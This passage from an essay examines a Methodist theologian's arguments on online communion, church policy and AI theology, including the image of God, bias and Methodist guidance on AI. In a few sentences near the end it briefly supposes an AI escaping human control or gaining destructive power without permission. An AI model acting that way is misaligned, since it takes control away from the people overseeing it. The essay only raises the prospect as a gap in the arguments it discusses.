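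To keep the commitments on leading and voting, a congregation would need much more than a camera at the back of the church. It would have to change its meetings, elections and choice of leaders. But the Charter has no means of enforcement. Endorsement is free, and a church that signs gets a certificate to print and a badge for its emails.

In his article supporting the Charter at its launch, Phillips wrote that as many as 16 million people wanted to take part in church online, which he called a 400 per cent rise on ordinary attendance. The figure probably comes from a poll for his Durham research group, in which one person in four had taken part in organised online worship in the summer of 2020. A quarter of the British population is about 16 million. Some of these people may have watched a single service while they were stuck at home, so comparing them with the four million or so who go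 to church on an average Sunday is misleading.

He also appealed to the New Testament. The first Christians met in borrowed houses and halls, and Jesus told a Samaritan woman that true worship would not depend on a particular mountain or on Jerusalem. This is good evidence that a church does not need a church building, but weaker evidence for worship online, because the first Christians still met in person and ate together.

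### Communion through a screen

Holy Communion was the hardest case for anyone who held that online worship was as valid as worship in person. At Communion, also called the Lord's Supper or the Eucharist, Christians share bread and wine as Jesus did with his disciples on the night before he died.

In an online communion, a minister leads a live service, on Zoom for example, and worshippers at home put out bread and grape juice, since British Methodists use wine without alcohol. In *Holy Communion and Online Worship* (2021), the Methodist Church's Faith and Order Committee suggested that they cover these with a white cloth and uncover them together. The minister takes bread and wine, says a prayer of thanksgiving and breaks the bread. Everyone then eats and drinks what is in front of them and reverently finishes whatever they have used. In "spiritual communion", which other churches adopted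 during lockdown, only the priest eats and drinks, and the people watching pray for the same grace.

Phillips had defended online communion long before the pandemic. In Christian Today's *Twitter Communions* in 2015, he said that "of course" God could bless bread and wine in different places. The argument starts from the belief that God, not the minister, consecrates the bread and wine. It holds that God is as close to a kitchen table in another town as to the minister's table, so one prayer can serve for both, and that God joins the worshippers to one another wherever they are. Phillips concluded that the obstacle was the big denominations' customs, not their theology.

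### One table, one loaf

The Methodist Church took the opposite view at the time. After a minister proposed to hold communion on Twitter, the South-East District asked the 2011 Conference for a ruling. The Faith and Order Committee responded in *Holy Communion Mediated Through Social Media* (2015), which objected on theological grounds.

The committee first argued that a sacrament is a physical sign of something God does, and that the people who gather for communion are part of that sign. Christ took a body that his disciples could see and touch, so the committee held that the Church, as the body of Christ, must also be visible and tangible. It accepted that people can be present to each other online in some sense but considered this presence "essentially cognitive and disembodied". People online cannot shake hands at the Peace, when worshippers greet one another as a sign of reconciliation.

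The second objection concerned the minister's actions. At the Last Supper Jesus took bread, gave thanks, broke it and gave it to the disciples, and the minister does the same four things on his behalf. Worshippers at home would do three of them for themselves, and so would be helping themselves to bread they should receive as if from Christ.

Finally, Paul told the Corinthians that "we who are many are one body" because they all shared one bread. The committee argued that separate bread and wine in separate houses contradict this. It knew that most Methodists already drink from individual cups, but those come from the same table. It called such habits an impaired sign and remote communion a failed one, in the same class as communion with pizza and Coca-Cola. Housebound members could already have communion at home, or receive bread and wine brought from a church service.

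Phillips's argument about God's power over distance did not answer the committee's main objection, which concerned what the rite shows. The committee did not deny that God can bless bread in two places at once, and it expressly rejected the idea that communion consists of eating bread that a minister has blessed.

The 2015 Conference treated the report as interim and asked for more work, with CODEC among those to be consulted. In 2018 the Conference adopted the ban. Other churches had similar rules. The Vatican had declared in 2002 that "There are no sacraments on the Internet" (Butler and Cocksworth, 2026, *Celebrating Holy Communion Online in the Methodist Church*).

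### The reply, and the change of policy

Phillips made a stronger reply in 2021, when he wrote that people on a sofa with a laptop "are not avatars" but real people with bodies, who have gathered to worship and who eat real bread. This directly answered the 2015 committee, which had called their presence disembodied. The committee's successors largely accepted the point, writing in 2021 that a streamed service has embodied people at both ends and that they still take part through their senses.

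He has also argued that worship has always depended on technology. Architecture, writing, printed liturgies and music all mediate between worshippers and God, and people stop noticing them once they are familiar. On this view a church building is an old medium and Zoom is a new one, and those who insist on the building risk confining God to it. This answers anyone who thinks worship is direct in church but not online. The 2015 committee did not hold that view and assumed that technology had always shaped worship. Its members could agree with everything Phillips says about buildings and still hold that a single loaf is the one medium a church may not replace, because Jesus chose it.

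His appeal to inclusion did more to change minds. In 2015 the committee had said that "a few exceptional cases" of isolation were no reason to depart from tradition. Five years later nearly every Methodist was isolated. Phillips argued that a ban would still exclude disabled people, carers and shift workers after the buildings reopened. Home visits were already meant to serve some of them, but a visit does not include them in the congregation's own service.

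The Conference lifted the ban in 2021 by 217 votes to 65, for a trial period that began on 1 September. It required services to be live, open to the public and approved by the circuit superintendent, and did not oblige any minister to lead one against his or her convictions. The requirement that services be live is hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise of services on demand, since a shift worker who watches the recording that evening cannot share in the communion. Phillips reported the opponents' complaints fairly. They still doubted that online worship was embodied enough, and thought the Church had put experience before theology and rushed the decision.

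The 2021 committee also warned Methodists not to cast supporters of change as Wesley's heirs and doubters as his enemies, an argument Phillips had come close to making in 2016. It noted that Wesley refused to let his unordained preachers preside at communion.

The Conference later extended the trial to 2026, and Butler and Cocksworth used the time to study five churches that offered online communion or streamed services. They found that some people took part more deeply online than they had in a building. Most of these people had chosen to worship online, and at one large church only one regular online worshipper agreed to an interview. The study shows that online communion can mean a great deal to those who want it, but it cannot settle whether the 2015 committee was right about the sign. Theologians elsewhere have also moved towards Phillips's view, though not all go as far as he does.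 The Baptist Steve Holmes thinks online communion is "sub optimal" but still a true sacrament.

In the summer of 2026 the Conference decided that Methodists should generally be free to hold communion online. It then sent the decision to the district synods for their views, according to the Methodist Church's *Online Celebrations of Holy Communion and Predominantly Online Churches* (2026). The Conference will confirm or change its decision in 2027, and the trial continues in the meantime.

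## Artificial intelligence and the image of God

Phillips defended online communion by arguing that God can work through any medium. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case, because a chatbot can compose a sermon or prayer, not only transmit one. Christian discussion of AI usually starts from Genesis, where God makes human beings in his image. Theologians call this the imago Dei and have never agreed on what it consists of. Some identify it with reason, others with a relationship to God or the duty to look after the earth. A machine that appears to reason poses the most difficulty for the first view.

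### A tool and its makers

Phillips's main statement on AI exists in two versions. He wrote the first for Premier, to open a month of articles and videos on the subject. In *Can AI bring out the best of us?* (January 2022), he wrote that machines taking over the world were "a long way down the road". He disliked pictures of thoughtful androids and preferred to talk about machine learning, in which a computer learns from data how to solve one kind of problem. His examples included climate forecasting, the search for new antibiotics and Google Maps, which uses data from drivers' phones to predict traffic jams and reroute drivers, sometimes into a ford.

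The second version is undated, but it discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *Artificial intelligence*, Phillips now thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might arrive "one day soon". He didn't explain the change, though ChatGPT is the obvious reason. Until AGI came, he thought of AI as a set of helpful routines, like the paperclip in Microsoft Word or the self-service till at Tesco. That comparison is now badly out of date, since by late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

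Phillips saw AI as a tool, and toolmaking as a use of the intelligence God gave people. An AI system was therefore "only as good, or bad, as its coder", or as the material it learned from. He gave an example from policing. A city's old crime records show many offences in a poor district but not the unemployment or racism behind them. A program that learns from those records sends more officers there, and they find more crime, which seems to prove the program right.

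Phillips also ran a small test, searching Google for "cute baby images" with cookies off and his browser in private mode. Of the first 50 results, 45 showed white babies, though he had just written that such searches returned only white babies. This was a single search, and Google may have fitted the results to a user in Britain, where most babies are white. The count also cannot show whether the cause was the photographs people post, the labels they attach or Google's ranking. The later version repeats the words "I just checked this" with the same figures, so he probably copied the passage without running the search again.

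Phillips drew on Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* to describe the wider harms of AI. Crawford argues that AI consists of concrete buildings, server farms and rare minerals, often mined in terrible conditions, and that it is neither artificial nor intelligent. She calls it a registry of power, the latest way for the rich to extract wealth from the earth at everyone else's expense. Phillips added that nobody knows how the brain produces intelligence and that the brain works only as part of a body, so even a perfect electronic copy of one might not be an intelligent being. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a machine could be a creature like us, but they have little bearing on what a machine can do, and the dangers he described depend on that.

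Phillips then asked whether Christians should have anything to do with AI, and answered with ten principles by Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on a House of Lords committee on AI. Croft wanted AI to benefit everyone, reduce inequality and add to human work instead of replacing it. He also wanted developers to be open about how it works and to respect privacy, and held that nobody should give AI independent power to hurt or destroy. Phillips praised the principles because they put human beings ahead of the technology firms.

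Yet near the end of the later version, Phillips wondered whether AI should protect "all life, or all intelligence" instead of favouring humans. Croft's principles would let people switch off any machine that harmed them, but a rule protecting all intelligence might also protect the machine. Phillips called AI ethics "another story" and did not pursue the question.

### Is AI neutral?

The introductory line above the later version says that Phillips considers AI "a morally neutral tool". An editor probably wrote that line, because the phrase does not appear in the article. Phillips wrote that there is nothing "inherently bad" about AI, which is a weaker claim. AI in general may be neither good nor evil, but a program that contains its coder's prejudices is not neutral.

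Writing for scholars in 2023, Phillips came close to the opposite view. He said digital technology often seems to be an active agent, and drew on the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who thought technology had become a system with its own momentum that forces people to act in ways that strengthen it. Phillips complained that society lets the technology industry proclaim the innocence of machine learning while its server farms produce more carbon emissions than aviation, though the comparison fits the digital industry as a whole better than server farms alone. But he wondered in passing whether what people do with technology is more worrying than what it does to them. The later popular article lists this work as related research but does not mention the difference.

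In 2026 some church leaders and theologians more openly rejected the idea that technology is neutral. On 5 June the Archbishop of Canterbury (2026), Sarah Mullally, opened a House of Lords debate on AI and told developers to consider what beliefs underpin their models, "for there is no such thing as values-neutral technology". She pointed, as Phillips had, to bias in code and data. She also gave a stronger example, a Durham University report on chatbots that act out rape and child abuse with their users. Mullally said that the companies' design choices encourage this, so misuse is not solely to blame.

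Shillaker (2026), in *AI and the believer*, a newsletter article for Highland Theological College, was more cautious and called the claim of neutrality debatable. He argued that companies need a return on their investment and may therefore design a product to change its users' behaviour. He also noted that a machine-learning system can base its decisions on principles it has learned by itself, which its developers cannot see. This is a problem for Phillips's remark about coders, because a developer may know that such a system behaves badly but be unable to trace the fault to a line of code or a particular document.

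Phillips's two positions can still be compatible. People are responsible for the tools they make, and those tools then change the people who use them. Mullally would probably agree, but this view largely contradicts the idea that tools are neutral.

### Transhumanism and human dignity

The 2023 work also deals with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Phillips described medical, cryogenic and digital versions, in which people hope to alter their genes, be frozen until science can revive them, or upload their minds to a computer. He asked whether people who changed themselves so much would still bear God's image or would be "losing or loosing" it.

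He considered two answers. Amber Case, who gave a popular talk called "We are all cyborgs now", argues that people have always used outside materials to survive in hostile places. If she is right, a pacemaker threatens the image of God no more than a fur coat does. Phillips also took seriously the media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist's view that the danger lies in refusing to accept that we are mortal. The two views are compatible if one can distinguish technology that helps people live a mortal life from technology meant to escape mortality. A drug that added fifty healthy years would be hard to classify, and Phillips left the question open.

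Phillips was drawn to the theologian Elaine Graham's idea, which connects the image of God with the human ability to imagine and build new worlds. He preferred this to readings of Genesis that allow people to plunder the earth, but admitted that, as a technologist, he was prone to create God in his own image. Graham's idea has a weakness when applied to AI, because a machine might also learn to build new worlds.

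Phillips's criticism of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information whom he calls Ludovico, suggests a firmer basis. Floridi regards everything that exists as part of an "infosphere". In a 2002 paper he borrowed an idea from object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software out of packages of data called objects. Every moral act has an agent, who acts, and a patient, who is acted upon. If we describe them abstractly enough, both are packages of structured data, and Floridi argued that such packages can have moral worth. In his example the agent is something like a computer program and the patient is a woman, and Phillips took him to mean that both deserve the same dignity.

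Phillips objected most to a passage in which Floridi asks whether a brain-dead patient should have the same dignity as an able-bodied one. He read Floridi as tying dignity to what people can do rather than what they are. Phillips called this precarious at a time when society is trying to include people who differ from somebody's idea of perfection. He also cited the philosopher Rafael Capurro, who replied to Floridi that value comes from our relationships with others and is not a property of things. Phillips noted that God has no place in the infosphere.

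The complaints are hard to reconcile, because if Floridi gives every package of information equal dignity, he cannot also make dignity depend on ability. Floridi was arguing against Kant, who based dignity on reason, and he may have used the brain-dead patient to show that Kant's test excludes too many people. But Phillips's principle does not depend on his reading of Floridi. If people have dignity because of what they are, a more intelligent machine does not reduce that dignity. Capurro's view helps less here because some people now form relationships with chatbots.

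### The robot in Wittenberg

In a July 2026 essay for Salt&Light, Phillips discussed BlessU-2, a robot that stood in Wittenberg in 2017 during the celebrations of the Reformation's 500th anniversary. It raised its arms, flashed its lights and printed out a blessing in one of five languages. Many of the people who queued for it said afterwards that they felt blessed. Neither Phillips nor Ilona Nord, a German theologian who studied such encounters, dismissed what they said, but Phillips insisted that feeling blessed and being blessed are "not automatically the same".

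This useful distinction also applies to his other causes. The Methodists who told Butler and Cocksworth how deeply they took part in online worship were also describing an experience, which cannot by itself prove that they received a sacrament.

Phillips borrowed Heidi Campbell's advice to avoid two extremes. One is to say that the robot gave the blessing and so took over a sacred act. Phillips replied that God has woven his image into the core of human beings and that a machine cannot take on that role. "How, after all, do you code the imago Dei in Python?" he asked. The other is to conclude that, because a robot cannot bless, God was not at work in the queue. Phillips was unwilling to draw that conclusion. Presses have printed Bibles since Gutenberg, and Christians still find God's word in them. In the Old Testament, God spoke through a burning bush and the prophet Balaam's donkey. Phillips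 wondered whether God might also speak through sermon notes that a preacher had drafted with Claude or ChatGPT.

The printing press is a good comparison for BlessU-2, which handed out printed blessings, but a poor one for ChatGPT. A press copies words that somebody wrote and the Church accepted as scripture, whereas a chatbot composes new ones. Balaam's donkey is a closer comparison because its words were also new, but the narrator of that story tells the reader that God opened its mouth. Someone reading a chatbot's sermon has no narrator to say whether God is speaking through it. Phillips shows that a believer should not rule out God's use of a machine, but he gives no test for recognising when God is using one.

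### Could an AI be converted?

During his Durham years, Phillips was already asking whether a machine might need God. When he and his colleagues defined digital theology in 2019, they asked, as one example, whether "an AI independent of human control" would "perceive a need for forgiveness or salvation", but did not answer the question.

Phillips returned to the subject seven years later as the main speaker at a conference on AI in Singapore. The Biblical Graduate School of Theology and Bethesda (Katong) Church organised it for two Saturdays, 15 and 22 August 2026. For the first day he planned live theological conversations with Claude and Grok, followed by a discussion of whether AI "could ever be converted". According to Salt&Light's *AI AND THE CHURCH COMMUNITY CONFERENCE*, the organisers also planned to look at the companion chatbot Replika and at agentic tools, which carry out tasks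 on their own. The second day was to cover case studies from churches and include a session on pastoral care and "the Irreplaceable Human". Each day was to end with the Examen, an old form of prayer in which people look back over what has happened.

A conversation with Claude cannot settle whether an AI can be converted. Companies train such models on huge amounts of text, including sermons and accounts of conversion, so one would expect a fluent confession of sin whether or not anything lies behind it. Phillips's distinction applies again, since sounding converted does not automatically mean being converted. Conversion also assumes someone who has done wrong and can answer for it. Phillips holds that machines do not bear God's image, so he might have been expected to say no, and it is to his credit that he wanted to discuss the question.

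The Biblical Graduate School of Theology advertised a course on AI by Phillips, scheduled for six Thursday evenings between August and October 2026. It covers how AI works, how it affects the spiritual life and how ministers might use it for sermons, evangelism, pastoral care and administration. According to his biography there, he has taught on faith and AI in Ukraine and Hong Kong and had a place at the British government's first Faith and AI Symposium in 2023. Global Connections also listed him as a speaker at *AI and the Kingdom*, a day conference on the practical use of AI.

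Phillips often speaks about AI but has written almost nothing about it escaping human control. In 2019 he and his colleagues imagined an AI that had done so, but they asked about its salvation rather than the danger to people. In 2022 he put the prospect far in the future. In the later version, with AGI perhaps coming soon, he gave it part of a sentence, saying that science fiction had already imagined an AI deciding that human life is a cancer on the planet. His example was *Interstellar*, but the robots in that film are loyal. He may have meant *The Matrix*, in which a program calls humanity a cancer. He then asked whether AI should avoid fossil fuels. Croft's ban on giving AI the power to destroy comes closest to addressing the problem, but it does not cover an AI that gains such power without permission.

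### The Methodist report

The Methodist Church considered AI in 2024 at the request of its Cambridge Circuit. The circuit cited open letters from academics and industry leaders warning of the threat from AI. It wanted the Faith and Order Committee to study the image of God, computer-written sermons and prayers, online communion, and which of a minister's functions AI could perform. The Conference assigned the work to a broader working group, which reported in *Artificial Intelligence Report* (2026).

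Phillips seems to have had no part in the report. The Methodist Church's list of the group's seven members includes Mark Rowland, the Faith and Order Committee's Secretary, but not Phillips, and the report does not name him. Phillips's term as the committee's chair was due to start two months after the Conference debated the report.

Izzy Solomon, a researcher at Edinburgh and a member of the group, surveyed 291 Methodists. About half of the ministers and lay leaders used AI in their work, most often for sermons, prayers, study and administration, but hardly any used it for pastoral care. Around four fifths of respondents had ethical concerns, and a similar share wanted the Church to engage with AI. The respondents were volunteers, so people already interested in the subject were probably over-represented, and there were too few younger adults. Solomon also met a woman who used ChatGPT to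 write prayers because she "didn't want to embarrass anyone with a jumbled prayer". Solomon thought some messiness was part of the point of prayer.

The working group was more careful than Phillips about the image of God. Its members warned against a "God of the gaps", who explains only what science cannot yet explain and so has a smaller role after each discovery. They said the image of God would shrink in the same way if Christians located it in whatever AI cannot yet do. Phillips's joke about Python runs that risk, because somebody might take it as a challenge. The group quoted the theologian Marius Dorobantu, who finds likeness to God in empathy, forgiveness and meekness more than in intelligence. But chatbots already imitate empathy, so this list could shrink too. The members said that Christians need an account that would survive "extraordinarily advanced technology", but they did not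 supply one. Phillips's principle that dignity comes from what people are, whatever they can do, would be a good start.

In their practical guidance, they said that AI may assist with ministry but cannot exercise it. They added that people who use AI remain responsible for the result, should be honest about using it, and should keep confidential information out of systems whose handling of data is unclear. Like Crawford, the members asked whose labour makes AI possible and who is harmed by its environmental effects. They said that a human being should write and deliver sermons and prayers, although they allowed some help with wording. A preacher who let Claude draft a whole sermon would exceed what they allowed. Phillips's essay does not contradict this advice, since God's use of Balaam's donkey is no reason for churches to appoint non-human preachers.

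*Methodist Conference debates AI* (2026), the Methodist Church's account of the debate, reports a worry that preachers who generate their sermons with AI would learn less theology and connect less well with their hearers. The Conference called for guidance across the Church and asked the Ministries Committee to consider how to include AI in training for ministers and lay people. Neither this account nor the working group's report discusses AI escaping human control, although the Cambridge Circuit had begun with the warnings in the open letters. The working group also left AI and online communion for later.
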